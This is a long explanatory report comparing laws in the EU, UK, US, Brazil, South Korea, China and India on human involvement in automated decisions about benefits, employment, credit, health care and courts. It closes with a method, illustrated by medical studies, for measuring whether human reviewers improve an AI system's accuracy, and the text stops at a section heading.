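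If people really did decide every permanent deactivation, as this defence claims, those decisions would fall outside Article 22, and records of what the reviewers read and changed could help to show whether they did. The other points matter less. Letting drivers dispute a suspension afterwards does not show that a person took part in imposing it. The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension may be significant, because a driver who loses a week's income may be unable to pay the rent. It is harder to say that of a suspension that staff lift within an hour.

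Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has made a final ruling. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, so a smaller organisation should not expect a penalty this large. It could still face the same finding if it suspends people first and involves a reviewer only when they complain.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act instead regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk list, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, as well as systems for recruitment and credit scoring. Software that only applies rules written entirely by people is generally not an "AI system" under the Act. If the benefits office replaced its model with a fixed income threshold, the Act's oversight rules would probably not apply, but the office would still have to consider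 Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly addressed to the developer, which it calls the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
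- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 names a psychological tendency, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) lists awareness of this bias among the ways Article 14 gives oversight a practical form. But the article only requires the provider to make awareness possible, and experiments are needed to show whether awareness changes what reviewers do. Under a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can make exceptions for police and border work.

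Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A benefits office would not meet Article 26 if it assigned oversight to a clerk who lacked the authority to change a refusal.

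Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't generally require a person to approve every decision. A trained supervisor who monitors the software and can stop it could satisfy both. But the decisions in letters the supervisor never opened would still be automated under the GDPR, and the office would need an exception for them. A supplier's statement that its product complies with the AI Act therefore doesn't establish that the office may use it to refuse claims automatically.

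### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because it feared that keeping that date would raise costs. The dates below come from the amended text in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
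| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An existing system comes under the rules earlier if its design changes significantly after the relevant start date. If the benefits office launched its model in March 2027 and made no significant design changes, it would have until August 2030 to comply. If it launched the same model in January 2028, it would have to comply from launch. A private bank already using a credit model before December 2027 has no final deadline, so it could keep using the model indefinitely without meeting these duties if it made no significant design changes.

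The amendments also allow the Commission to limit some requirements for Annex I products, including those in Article 14, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. They soften a general duty to train staff as well. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This duty is separate from the one in Article 26 to choose trained overseers.

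None of these postponements affects the GDPR. Until December 2027, an office with a new high-risk system has no duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer, but it can already break Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving significant decisions to software.

### France and Finland

The answer to the fourth question varies within the EU because national law can authorise automated decisions. France and Finland both let public authorities make some decisions automatically, but they set different limits.

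In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld such a law, which allowed an administrative decision to rest entirely on an algorithm, because of its safeguards (decision 2018-765 DC). The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. It may not decide by algorithm alone if secrecy rules prevent that explanation, if the decision would use sensitive data, or if someone has appealed to it against an earlier algorithmic decision.

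The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain in detail how the system treated a particular person. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, such as a model that retrains itself overnight on the previous day's claims, therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision. A machine-learning model could still be allowed if engineers trained it on past claims, fixed its rules, tested it and had the authority approve each new version, though even a fixed model may be hard to explain in the detail the Council requires. The invented disability model could not decide alone in any case, because it uses health data.

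Finland has a narrower rule. Under amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in May 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it requires individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law, so the authority cannot use a model that derives its own criteria from past cases. The person affected must generally be able to ask the authority for a free review of the decision, and an official must decide that review.

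Under the Finnish rule, a caseworker in the benefits office would judge whether a claimant can work, and software could then calculate the award and issue the letter. The caseworker makes the decision that needs judgement and does not have to check the arithmetic. This arrangement depends on the authority correctly identifying beforehand which matters need individual consideration. If the rules did not anticipate a claimant's unusual circumstances, the authority could treat the case as routine.

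### The British rules since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

Article 22A contains the definitions. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data. Under Article 22C, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect,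 so the definitions could change without another Act.

The difference is greatest for decisions that use no sensitive data. A British bank may refuse a loan automatically without obtaining explicit consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract, if it has another suitable legal basis and offers the safeguards. The invented benefits office gains much less because its model uses medical reports. It would need either explicit consent or both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a ground of substantial public interest.

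Police use of personal data for law enforcement comes under separate provisions in Britain, and under a separate directive in the EU.

### The British regulator's test of meaningful involvement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement has to be active and more than a "token gesture". A reviewer should:

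- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have suitable training in how the system works and where it fails;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the decisions outside the sample. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as taking part in its decisions.

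In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags that an employee is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement. In another example, a bank's credit limit decisions are automated because software sets the limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

The caseworker who reads each file and can change the result would meet this standard. The supervisor who picks out a few hundred of the 10,000 claims could be meaningfully involved in those decisions, but the others would remain automated. The manager who sets the score threshold takes no part in any individual decision, however much control he has over the system.

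The draft also interprets "decision" narrowly. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept and software applies that rule, the ICO says that a person made the decision. A system makes a decision when it evaluates personal information, for example to assess whether someone is a suitable tenant. Most systems for benefits or credit involve evaluation, but an office with a simple eligibility rule would have to consider which example its system resembles.

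The ICO recommends keeping a record of how the person was involved. A good record would show which documents the caseworker opened, what she concluded and whether she changed the recommendation, because a timestamp showing that someone pressed "approve" would prove little.

This guidance is still a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that it will inform a statutory code of practice, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the finished guidance "forthcoming" on 13 November. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

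### When an official relies on AI

The British safeguards in Article 22C let a claimant require human intervention when software refuses a claim, but not when a caseworker who was meaningfully involved refuses it after consulting the software. This is awkward because the AI system could have influenced both decisions equally, although the second claimant may have an ordinary right of appeal.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026), not the Huq who doubts a general right to a human decision, argues that an older public law duty on decision-makers to inform themselves adequately can help. In the Tameside case of 1976, the Education Secretary ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for them in time. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether the council could manage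 without them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq would apply this duty to the AI system as well as to the facts of the case. An official who relies substantially on a score may need to know whether the system suits the decision and how reliable it is. For disability claims, that could mean asking whether anyone has tested the model on people with the claimant's condition. How much she must find out would depend on the statute and how heavily she relies on the system.

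The duty offers limited protection, however. Under later case law, the public authority chooses what inquiries to make, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. Huq believes this standard can deal with AI, while Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar he cites, suggests stricter review when important rights are at risk. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it would not help someone rejected by a private employer.

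### Parliament's criticism

Before the 2025 Act's new rules took effect, critics said that it had gone too far. In November 2025 Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act had helped to "decimate" protection against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concludes that existing law has gaps that may leave people harmed by AI without redress. Many do not know that an AI system has affected them, which makes a right to contest its decisions hard to use. On automated decisions, Crick quotes the committee as saying that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form their own view rather than simply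 adopt the system's output.

The committee's wording on independence is more demanding in one respect than the ICO's draft. A caseworker could have training, authority and the full file and still accept the score because she saw it first. But independence is harder for an inspector to observe than authority, and the committee does not say how to measure it. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act within the time available.

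The committee wants an AI Bill, a new regulator and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It also recommends a duty to disclose when AI is in use and explain its purpose, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The government had two months to reply. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline. British offices therefore still have to work from Articles 22A to 22D and the ICO's unfinished guidance.

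## Why other countries answer differently

The invented benefits office could face different duties if it moved abroad, even with the same software. In Brazil, a claimant refused by software could ask for a review but could not insist that a person carry it out. In the United States, the office's duties would depend on whether it belonged to the federal government or a state. Legal tradition and enforcement explain some of these differences, and cost and the condition of the courts help explain others. The evidence that public opinion matters is weak.

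### Why California regulates one decision at a time

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. American law mostly regulates health care, credit and employment separately, so states that require human involvement in a decision usually add the requirement to their existing law on that subject. The result depends heavily on what the older law already protected.

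California already required that a licensed physician or another competent health professional make any decision by a health insurer to deny or change a request for care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) extended that rule to software, so an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on this ground. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. When an insurer tells a doctor that it has refused treatment, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

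The law has applied since 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California's "Physicians Make Decisions Act" Regulates the Use of AI*. It normally gives the insurer five business days to decide, and at most 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat, but it sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. A clinician with a long queue could meet every deadline by signing refusals she had barely read. That would breach her duty to consider the patient's history, but the patient would have trouble proving it.

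The legislature had less existing law to build on in employment than in health care. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so requiring a person to check a dismissal was a bigger change than requiring a clinician to check a refusal of care.

### What SB 947 requires of employers

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

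Most of the law's duties begin at a lower threshold, when an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) then requires the employer to have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone.

The law does not define "primarily". Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for dismissal and her manager glances at her attendance record before agreeing. The employer could argue that the manager relied on both the software and the record. If the case reaches court and someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. This burden of proof helps a prosecutor more than it helps the worker, because an employer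 that decides it did not rely "primarily" on the software will not tell her about it.

The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it or with other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The bill was stricter in June, when it required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026).

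Amazon's warehouses show why the change matters. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that in 2018 a lawyer for the company told the federal labour board that its system tracked productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed people and said supervisors could override it. Its Baltimore warehouse dismissed roughly 300 of about 2,500 full-time staff for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. The system counted the minutes when a worker's scanner was idle. A reviewer could confirm 40 idle minutes from the scanner log, but she would have to ask somebody who was there to learn that the conveyor belt had broken down.

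CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that a manager needs to look at evaluations, personnel files, work product and interviews. The statute only lists these as evidence the reviewer may use. Following the advice would still give an employer a more useful review than the law requires.

The employee learns that software was involved when she learns of the decision. The employer must give her a separate written notice stating that it primarily relied on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must also include a contact and explain that she can ask for a description of her own data. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements". The notice in SB 947 may help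 an employee find a mistake, but only after she has lost her job.

She can't sue under the Act, either. Digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the bill let workers bring their own claims before the legislature removed that right. The state's labour commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the Act, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

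The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer dismissed 300 people without any corroboration and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $150,000. Public enforcers can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, so the total could be higher. But a large employer might find the penalty alone cheaper than employing reviewers. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

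The Act also leaves some people out. A union can waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in another way. The June version covered independent contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts, but the final Act covers only employees. Ride-hailing companies in California treat their drivers as contractors, so the Act would probably not protect drivers like those in the Dutch case against Uber.

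### Federal agencies under the 2025 memo

The US federal government regulates its own use of AI through a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21. The memo, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect.

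Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the memo can apply whether or not a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. If the benefits office were a federal agency and its caseworkers nearly always followed the model, their signatures would not exempt the office from the memo's rules. It would have to test the model before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight.

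The remedies are weaker because agencies must offer timely human review and a chance to appeal only "when appropriate". An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver. Small pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memo does not bind private companies.

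*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memo and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. This shared origin helps explain why an administration that wanted to adopt AI faster kept a list of minimum safeguards. But a memo is easier to replace than a statute, and this one rescinded its predecessor on the day it appeared. The Federation of American Scientists warns that some agencies may struggle to develop the same safeguards as others, leaving people unevenly protected.

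### A right to review or a right to a human reviewer

Brazil, South Korea and China each have a general personal data law that covers automated decisions. The laws differ on what happens when someone objects to such a decision.

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally gave people a right to have "a natural person" review decisions that software had made alone. The government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a human reviewer in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision and Congress did not override him. In his veto message, Bolsonaro argued that human review of every such decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit. Article 20 now gives people a right to request a review but does not specify who conducts it. They can also ask for the criteria behind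 the decision. If the company withholds them as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

How much the missing words matter depends on what the review can change. If a bank's software recorded an applicant's income as 2,000 reais instead of 20,000, a second program could correct the figure and recalculate the score as well as a person could. But if the bank ran the same model on the same records, it would get the same answer. A human reviewer has an advantage when the applicant's explanation doesn't fit any field on the form, if the reviewer is allowed to act on it. Article 20 doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be re-examined or that the reviewer can overrule the model.

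People can still enforce the article. In 2024, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice applied it to a ride-hailing driver whose platform had suspended him. The court held that a platform could act immediately in a serious case, but had to tell the driver why and let him seek a review. Brazil's Senate has since passed an AI bill that would bring back a form of human review for high-risk systems. Operators should check whether it has become law.

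Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation. The organisation must then stop applying the decision, have a person process it again, explain it or take other necessary steps, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The right to refuse does not apply where the decision rests on consent, a contract or a specific law. Someone who consented to automated scoring when applying for a loan may therefore be entitled only to an explanation.

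A separate Korean statute covers public authorities. It allows them to issue fully automated decisions if a law authorises this, but not where the decision involves discretion. Finland's approach is similar.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires businesses that develop "high-impact" AI, or offer services based on it, to arrange human management and supervision. High-impact uses include loan screening and recruitment. The article doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to demand a reviewer, so an applicant who wants a person to reconsider her case has to rely on the data protection law instead. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

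Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law also gives people the right to refuse a decision that software made alone, and to demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. It requires transparent decisions and fair results, and forbids unreasonable differences in price. It does not specify what the organisation must do after a refusal. If a lender responds by ending the application, the applicant still has no loan.

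| Rule | When it applies | What the affected person can obtain | Must a person review the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss an employee | Notice with the decision, and a description of her data | Yes, before the employer acts |
| California, SB 1120 | An insurer refuses, delays or changes care as not medically necessary | Written reasons and a way to complain | Yes, a licensed clinician |
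| US federal memo | AI is a principal basis for a significant agency decision | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Usually, but the agency can waive it |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Software alone makes a decision affecting her interests | A review, and information about the criteria | No |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | A fully automated decision significantly affects her | An explanation and, in some cases, refusal | It is one way to respond to her request |
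| China, Article 24 | An automated decision has a major effect on her | An explanation, and refusal of a solely automated decision | The article doesn't specify |

These laws differ in who must act first. In California, the employer must act before the dismissal, even if the employee knows nothing about the software. In Brazil, South Korea and China, the affected person generally has to learn of the decision, understand that software made it, and object. This costs companies less, partly because many people never object.

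### Courts with too many cases

India's Supreme Court has proposed keeping AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority", even though the country's overloaded courts give it a strong reason to automate judgments. The court's AI committee published the draft regulations on 3 June 2026, when Indian courts had more than 56 million pending cases. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) quotes the draft at length.

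Some of its prohibitions would allow no exceptions. Courts could not use AI to decide cases, pass sentence, predict reoffending, assess whether someone should get bail or judge whether a witness is credible. The last three bans go further than keeping a judge in charge, since they would also cover tools that only advise her, such as the kind of risk score that Wisconsin's supreme court allowed at sentencing.

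The draft would let courts use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and checking documents. Backlogs may therefore influence which tasks courts automate first, but they don't determine who should decide a case. These tasks can still affect the outcome. If software mistranslates a witness's statement and the judge reads only the translation, she has no way to notice the error. The document was a consultation draft, so the final rules may differ.

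China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position on judges in opinions it issued in December 2022. AI may assist judges but not replace them, its results are only for reference, and judges remain responsible for their judgments. Users may choose whether to use the tools and can stop at any time.

The Chinese opinions leave more room for software to influence the judge. They encourage courts to develop many forms of assistance, including recommendations of similar cases, help with drafting and warnings about judgments that depart from comparable ones. Such a warning might catch an arbitrary sentence, but it might also discourage a judge from departing from the pattern for a good reason, particularly if her superiors can see it. The Indian draft avoids this risk for bail and sentencing by forbidding the scores, but it also gives up any benefit a good score could have added.

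### What opinion surveys can explain

Surveys give little support to the idea that legislators are simply following what their voters want, although none of the large surveys included quite the right question.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports nationally representative surveys in 25 countries, covering about 3,600 people in the United States and more than 28,000 elsewhere. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Brazilians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

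Concern about AI looks like a poor explanation on its own for why some countries have stricter laws. Concern is higher in the United States and Brazil than in South Korea, but the United States has no general federal right to human review, and Brazil dropped its requirement that a human do the review. South Korea lets people refuse some automated decisions. Three countries are too few to rule out a link.

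Trust in government could matter more. In the same survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. People who distrust their government might want a right they can enforce themselves, or they might oppose regulation altogether, so these figures don't show which law they would prefer.

A study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, also published in 2025, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. That majority could include both people who want a caseworker to read every refusal and people who only want safer chatbots. Both surveys predate the rapid advances of 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

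A survey taken after a law has passed can't show that public opinion caused the law, because the law may have reassured people or publicity about it may have worried them. A better test would be to ask people in several countries the same question about a specific decision, such as a benefit refusal, before and after their laws changed. Researchers would also need to tell them how often the software and the reviewer made mistakes, since someone who assumes that reviewers are reliable may answer differently after learning that reviewers often miss errors.

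### Human control over the use of force

Military decisions fall outside most of these laws. A person targeted in an attack has no right to appeal against it, and a government that accepts a slower procedure may worry that its rival won't.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

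"Involved" and "under control" could lead to different arrangements. An officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision. A general who sets the rules of engagement and can shut the system down might claim to control the system without seeing any target. Neither phrase specifies whether a person must examine each attack, how much time she needs, or what she must know about the target.

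The statements are still useful because they give diplomats an agreed principle to work from. But each side could honour its own version while using quite different weapons from the other, and neither has offered the other a way to check that it is complying. Employers and benefits offices should not treat the statements as a standard for civilian decisions.

### One strict standard or local variants

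An organisation that operates in several countries can apply its strictest procedure everywhere or adapt the procedure to each place. At a hypothetical delivery company, software recommends dismissing or suspending 20,000 workers a year: 3,000 in the EU, 2,000 in California, 10,000 in Brazil and 5,000 in South Korea. Each proper review takes 45 minutes.

If a person investigates every case before the company acts, the reviews take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time posts. If the company instead investigates every case in the EU and California but waits for a request in Brazil and South Korea, where 10% of workers ask, the reviews take 4,875 hours, or about three posts.

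The local approach needs about six fewer posts, but the company must keep separate instructions, notices and records for each country and have lawyers in each one follow changes in the law. It could also apply the wrong procedure to someone who lives in one country and works in another. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, about 1,500 of its recommendations in Brazil and South Korea are mistaken, and the company will miss the mistakes that affect people who never ask for a review.

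A company that uses a single standard still has to adapt it to local law, because no country's law is the strictest on every point. A careful review before dismissal might satisfy California's corroboration rule, but the company would still owe the employee the separate written notice. An insurer that used experienced caseworkers everywhere would still break California law if none of them held the required clinical licence.

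A common minimum with local additions is usually the better choice. For decisions that can cost someone her income, her home or necessary medical care, the minimum should include:

- a reviewer who examines the case before the organisation acts, and who has authority to reject the output;
- at least one relevant source of evidence other than the data behind the output;
- a chance for the affected person to reply, except where waiting would put someone in danger;
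- a record of what the reviewer read and why she agreed or disagreed.

Local staff can then add the notices, deadlines, licences and legal grounds that their law requires. For smaller decisions, such as the order in which a company answers complaints, local variants are reasonable and often cheaper. The company should also test the common procedure in each place, because using a bad review in four countries repeats its errors in all of them. A reviewer who reads the local language and understands local documents may improve decisions that a distant review centre would make worse.

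### Whether the differences are justified

One argument for different laws is that countries have different institutions. A strong union may protect a worker better than a reviewer her employer chose, so California has some reason to allow waivers in collective agreements. Human review also costs money that a poorer country might spend on more accurate records or quicker appeals. Bolsonaro's veto rested on a real trade-off, since a lender that has to pay for many reviews may charge more for loans or refuse small ones. But removing every guarantee of a human reviewer may not have been the best answer, because the provision he vetoed would have let the regulator take account of a company's size and the volume of its data.

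The opposing argument is that only differences in local conditions could justify giving people different protection from the same mistake. Suppose the same software wrongly suspends drivers in Amsterdam, São Paulo and Los Angeles because it mistakes a road closure for a fraudulent detour. All three lose the same income. The driver in Amsterdam can argue that the company had no right to leave the decision to software. The driver in São Paulo can demand a review, though software may carry that out too. SB 947 does not help the driver in Los Angeles if he is a contractor.

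A useful way to judge such a difference is to look for what replaces the reviewer. A Korean authority that automates only decisions without discretion provides a substitute, because an official still decides the questions that need judgement. A right to sue, regular audits or an independent tribunal could also be substitutes. SB 947 is harder to defend on this test because it gives contractors no substitute and leaves employees who cannot sue dependent on public officials who have many other laws to enforce.

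The test still doesn't show that the driver with the stronger legal right is better off in practice. Michigan's reviewers approved many false accusations of fraud, and a reviewer in Amsterdam could do the same. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often companies wrongly suspend or dismiss people under each law, and how quickly those people get their income back. The comparison cannot begin for SB 947 before July 2027, so California should start collecting figures on automated dismissals now to have a baseline from before the law.

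## Testing whether the reviewer improves the decisions

Without waiting for national figures, an office can test whether its own reviewers help. It can take a set of cases whose right answers it knows or can find out, and count the errors under each arrangement it might use. The benefits office could use old disability claims that it later investigated in full.

### Three results to compare

The test needs separate accuracy figures for caseworkers who decide without the model, the model without caseworkers, and caseworkers who see the model's recommendation. Many evaluations don't measure the model's accuracy on its own. They can show that people did better with AI than without it, but a buyer can easily mistake this for proof that the combination is the best option.

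*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks that show the danger of leaving out the AI's accuracy on its own. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Participants identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with the AI alone, adding people made the results four points worse on hotel reviews and 17 points better on birds. If the only comparison were with people working alone, the hotel task would look like the greater success, with a gain of 14 points against nine.

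The accuracy of the AI alone is usually the easiest figure to get, because software can process old cases overnight. It is useful even when the law requires a reviewer, because it shows how much accuracy, if any, the office loses in return for whatever else the reviewer provides, such as a hearing.

### Correct overrides minus harmful ones

For yes-or-no decisions, the comparison with the AI alone comes down to counting overrides. Suppose a reviewer decides N cases. Whenever she accepts the AI's output, she is right if the AI was right and wrong if it was wrong, so these cases can't create any difference between them. When she overrides the output, she gives the opposite answer. That gains one right decision if the AI was wrong and loses one if it was right. With C correct overrides and H harmful ones:

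accuracy with the reviewer − accuracy of the AI alone = (C − H) ÷ N

This holds regardless of how accurate the reviewer and the AI are, or why she disagrees with it. If a decision has more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which changes neither total.

The formula also saves work. If caseworkers override the model on 500 of 10,000 claims, the office has to establish the right answer only for those 500, or for a random sample of them. It would also have to investigate some accepted recommendations to learn how many of the model's errors the caseworkers missed.

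*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts for seven medical studies in which clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision.

In the first study, 12 radiologists made 1,548 decisions about knee MRI scans. They overrode the AI correctly 203 times and harmfully 249 times, so their overrides changed accuracy by (203 − 249) ÷ 1,548, a loss of 3.0 percentage points. The AI alone was right about 80% of the time. With its help, the radiologists were right about 77% of the time, one percentage point better than before they saw its answers.

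In another study, 21 endoscopists made 10,580 decisions about video clips of colorectal lesions, with 1,199 correct overrides of the AI and 424 harmful ones. Their overrides raised accuracy by (1,199 − 424) ÷ 10,580, or 7.3 percentage points, over the AI alone. The endoscopists were also 3.4 points more accurate with the AI than without it, so the combination outperformed both the AI and the endoscopists alone, a result known as human–AI synergy.

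The radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors, while the endoscopists corrected 42%. But the radiologists also overturned 20% of the AI's right answers, compared with 5.5% for the endoscopists. A hospital that tested only how many AI errors each group caught would have wrongly preferred the radiologists.

The same calculation for all seven studies gives these results, with changes in percentage points:

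| Study | AI | Decisions | Correct overrides | Harmful overrides | Change from AI alone | Change from clinicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 1,548 | 203 | 249 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 840 | 72 | 102 | −3.6 | +7.1 |
| Bleeding, colonoscopy video | Simulated | 5,149 | 414 | 702 | −5.6 | +4.9 |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | Simulated | 4,480 | 339 | 360 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
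| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | Simulated | 4,336 | 546 | 360 | +4.3 | +1.6 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 288 | 55 | 25 | +10.4 | +9.4 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 10,580 | 1,199 | 424 | +7.3 | +3.4 |

Clinicians did better with AI than on their own in all seven studies, but they beat the AI alone in only three. Five of the studies used simulated AI, whose mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than a real product's. The gains over the AI alone were largest in the two studies of real systems, but two studies are too few to show a pattern, and the X-ray study involved only seven orthopaedists.

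Some of the measured change may be due to chance. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of the change would be roughly √(C + H) ÷ N. For the knee scans that is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% range from a loss of 5.7 points to a loss of 0.3 points. The true range is wider because each radiologist read many scans and different radiologists read the same ones, so chance could explain the loss. The colorectal gain is far larger than its standard error of 0.4 points.

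A small test at the benefits office would have the same problem. Suppose caseworkers make 18 correct and 12 harmful overrides in 500 claims. The gain is 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1, so the office can't tell whether the caseworkers helped. With the same rates in 2,000 claims, the standard error would be half as large, which would be just about enough to tell.

### The Human Correction condition

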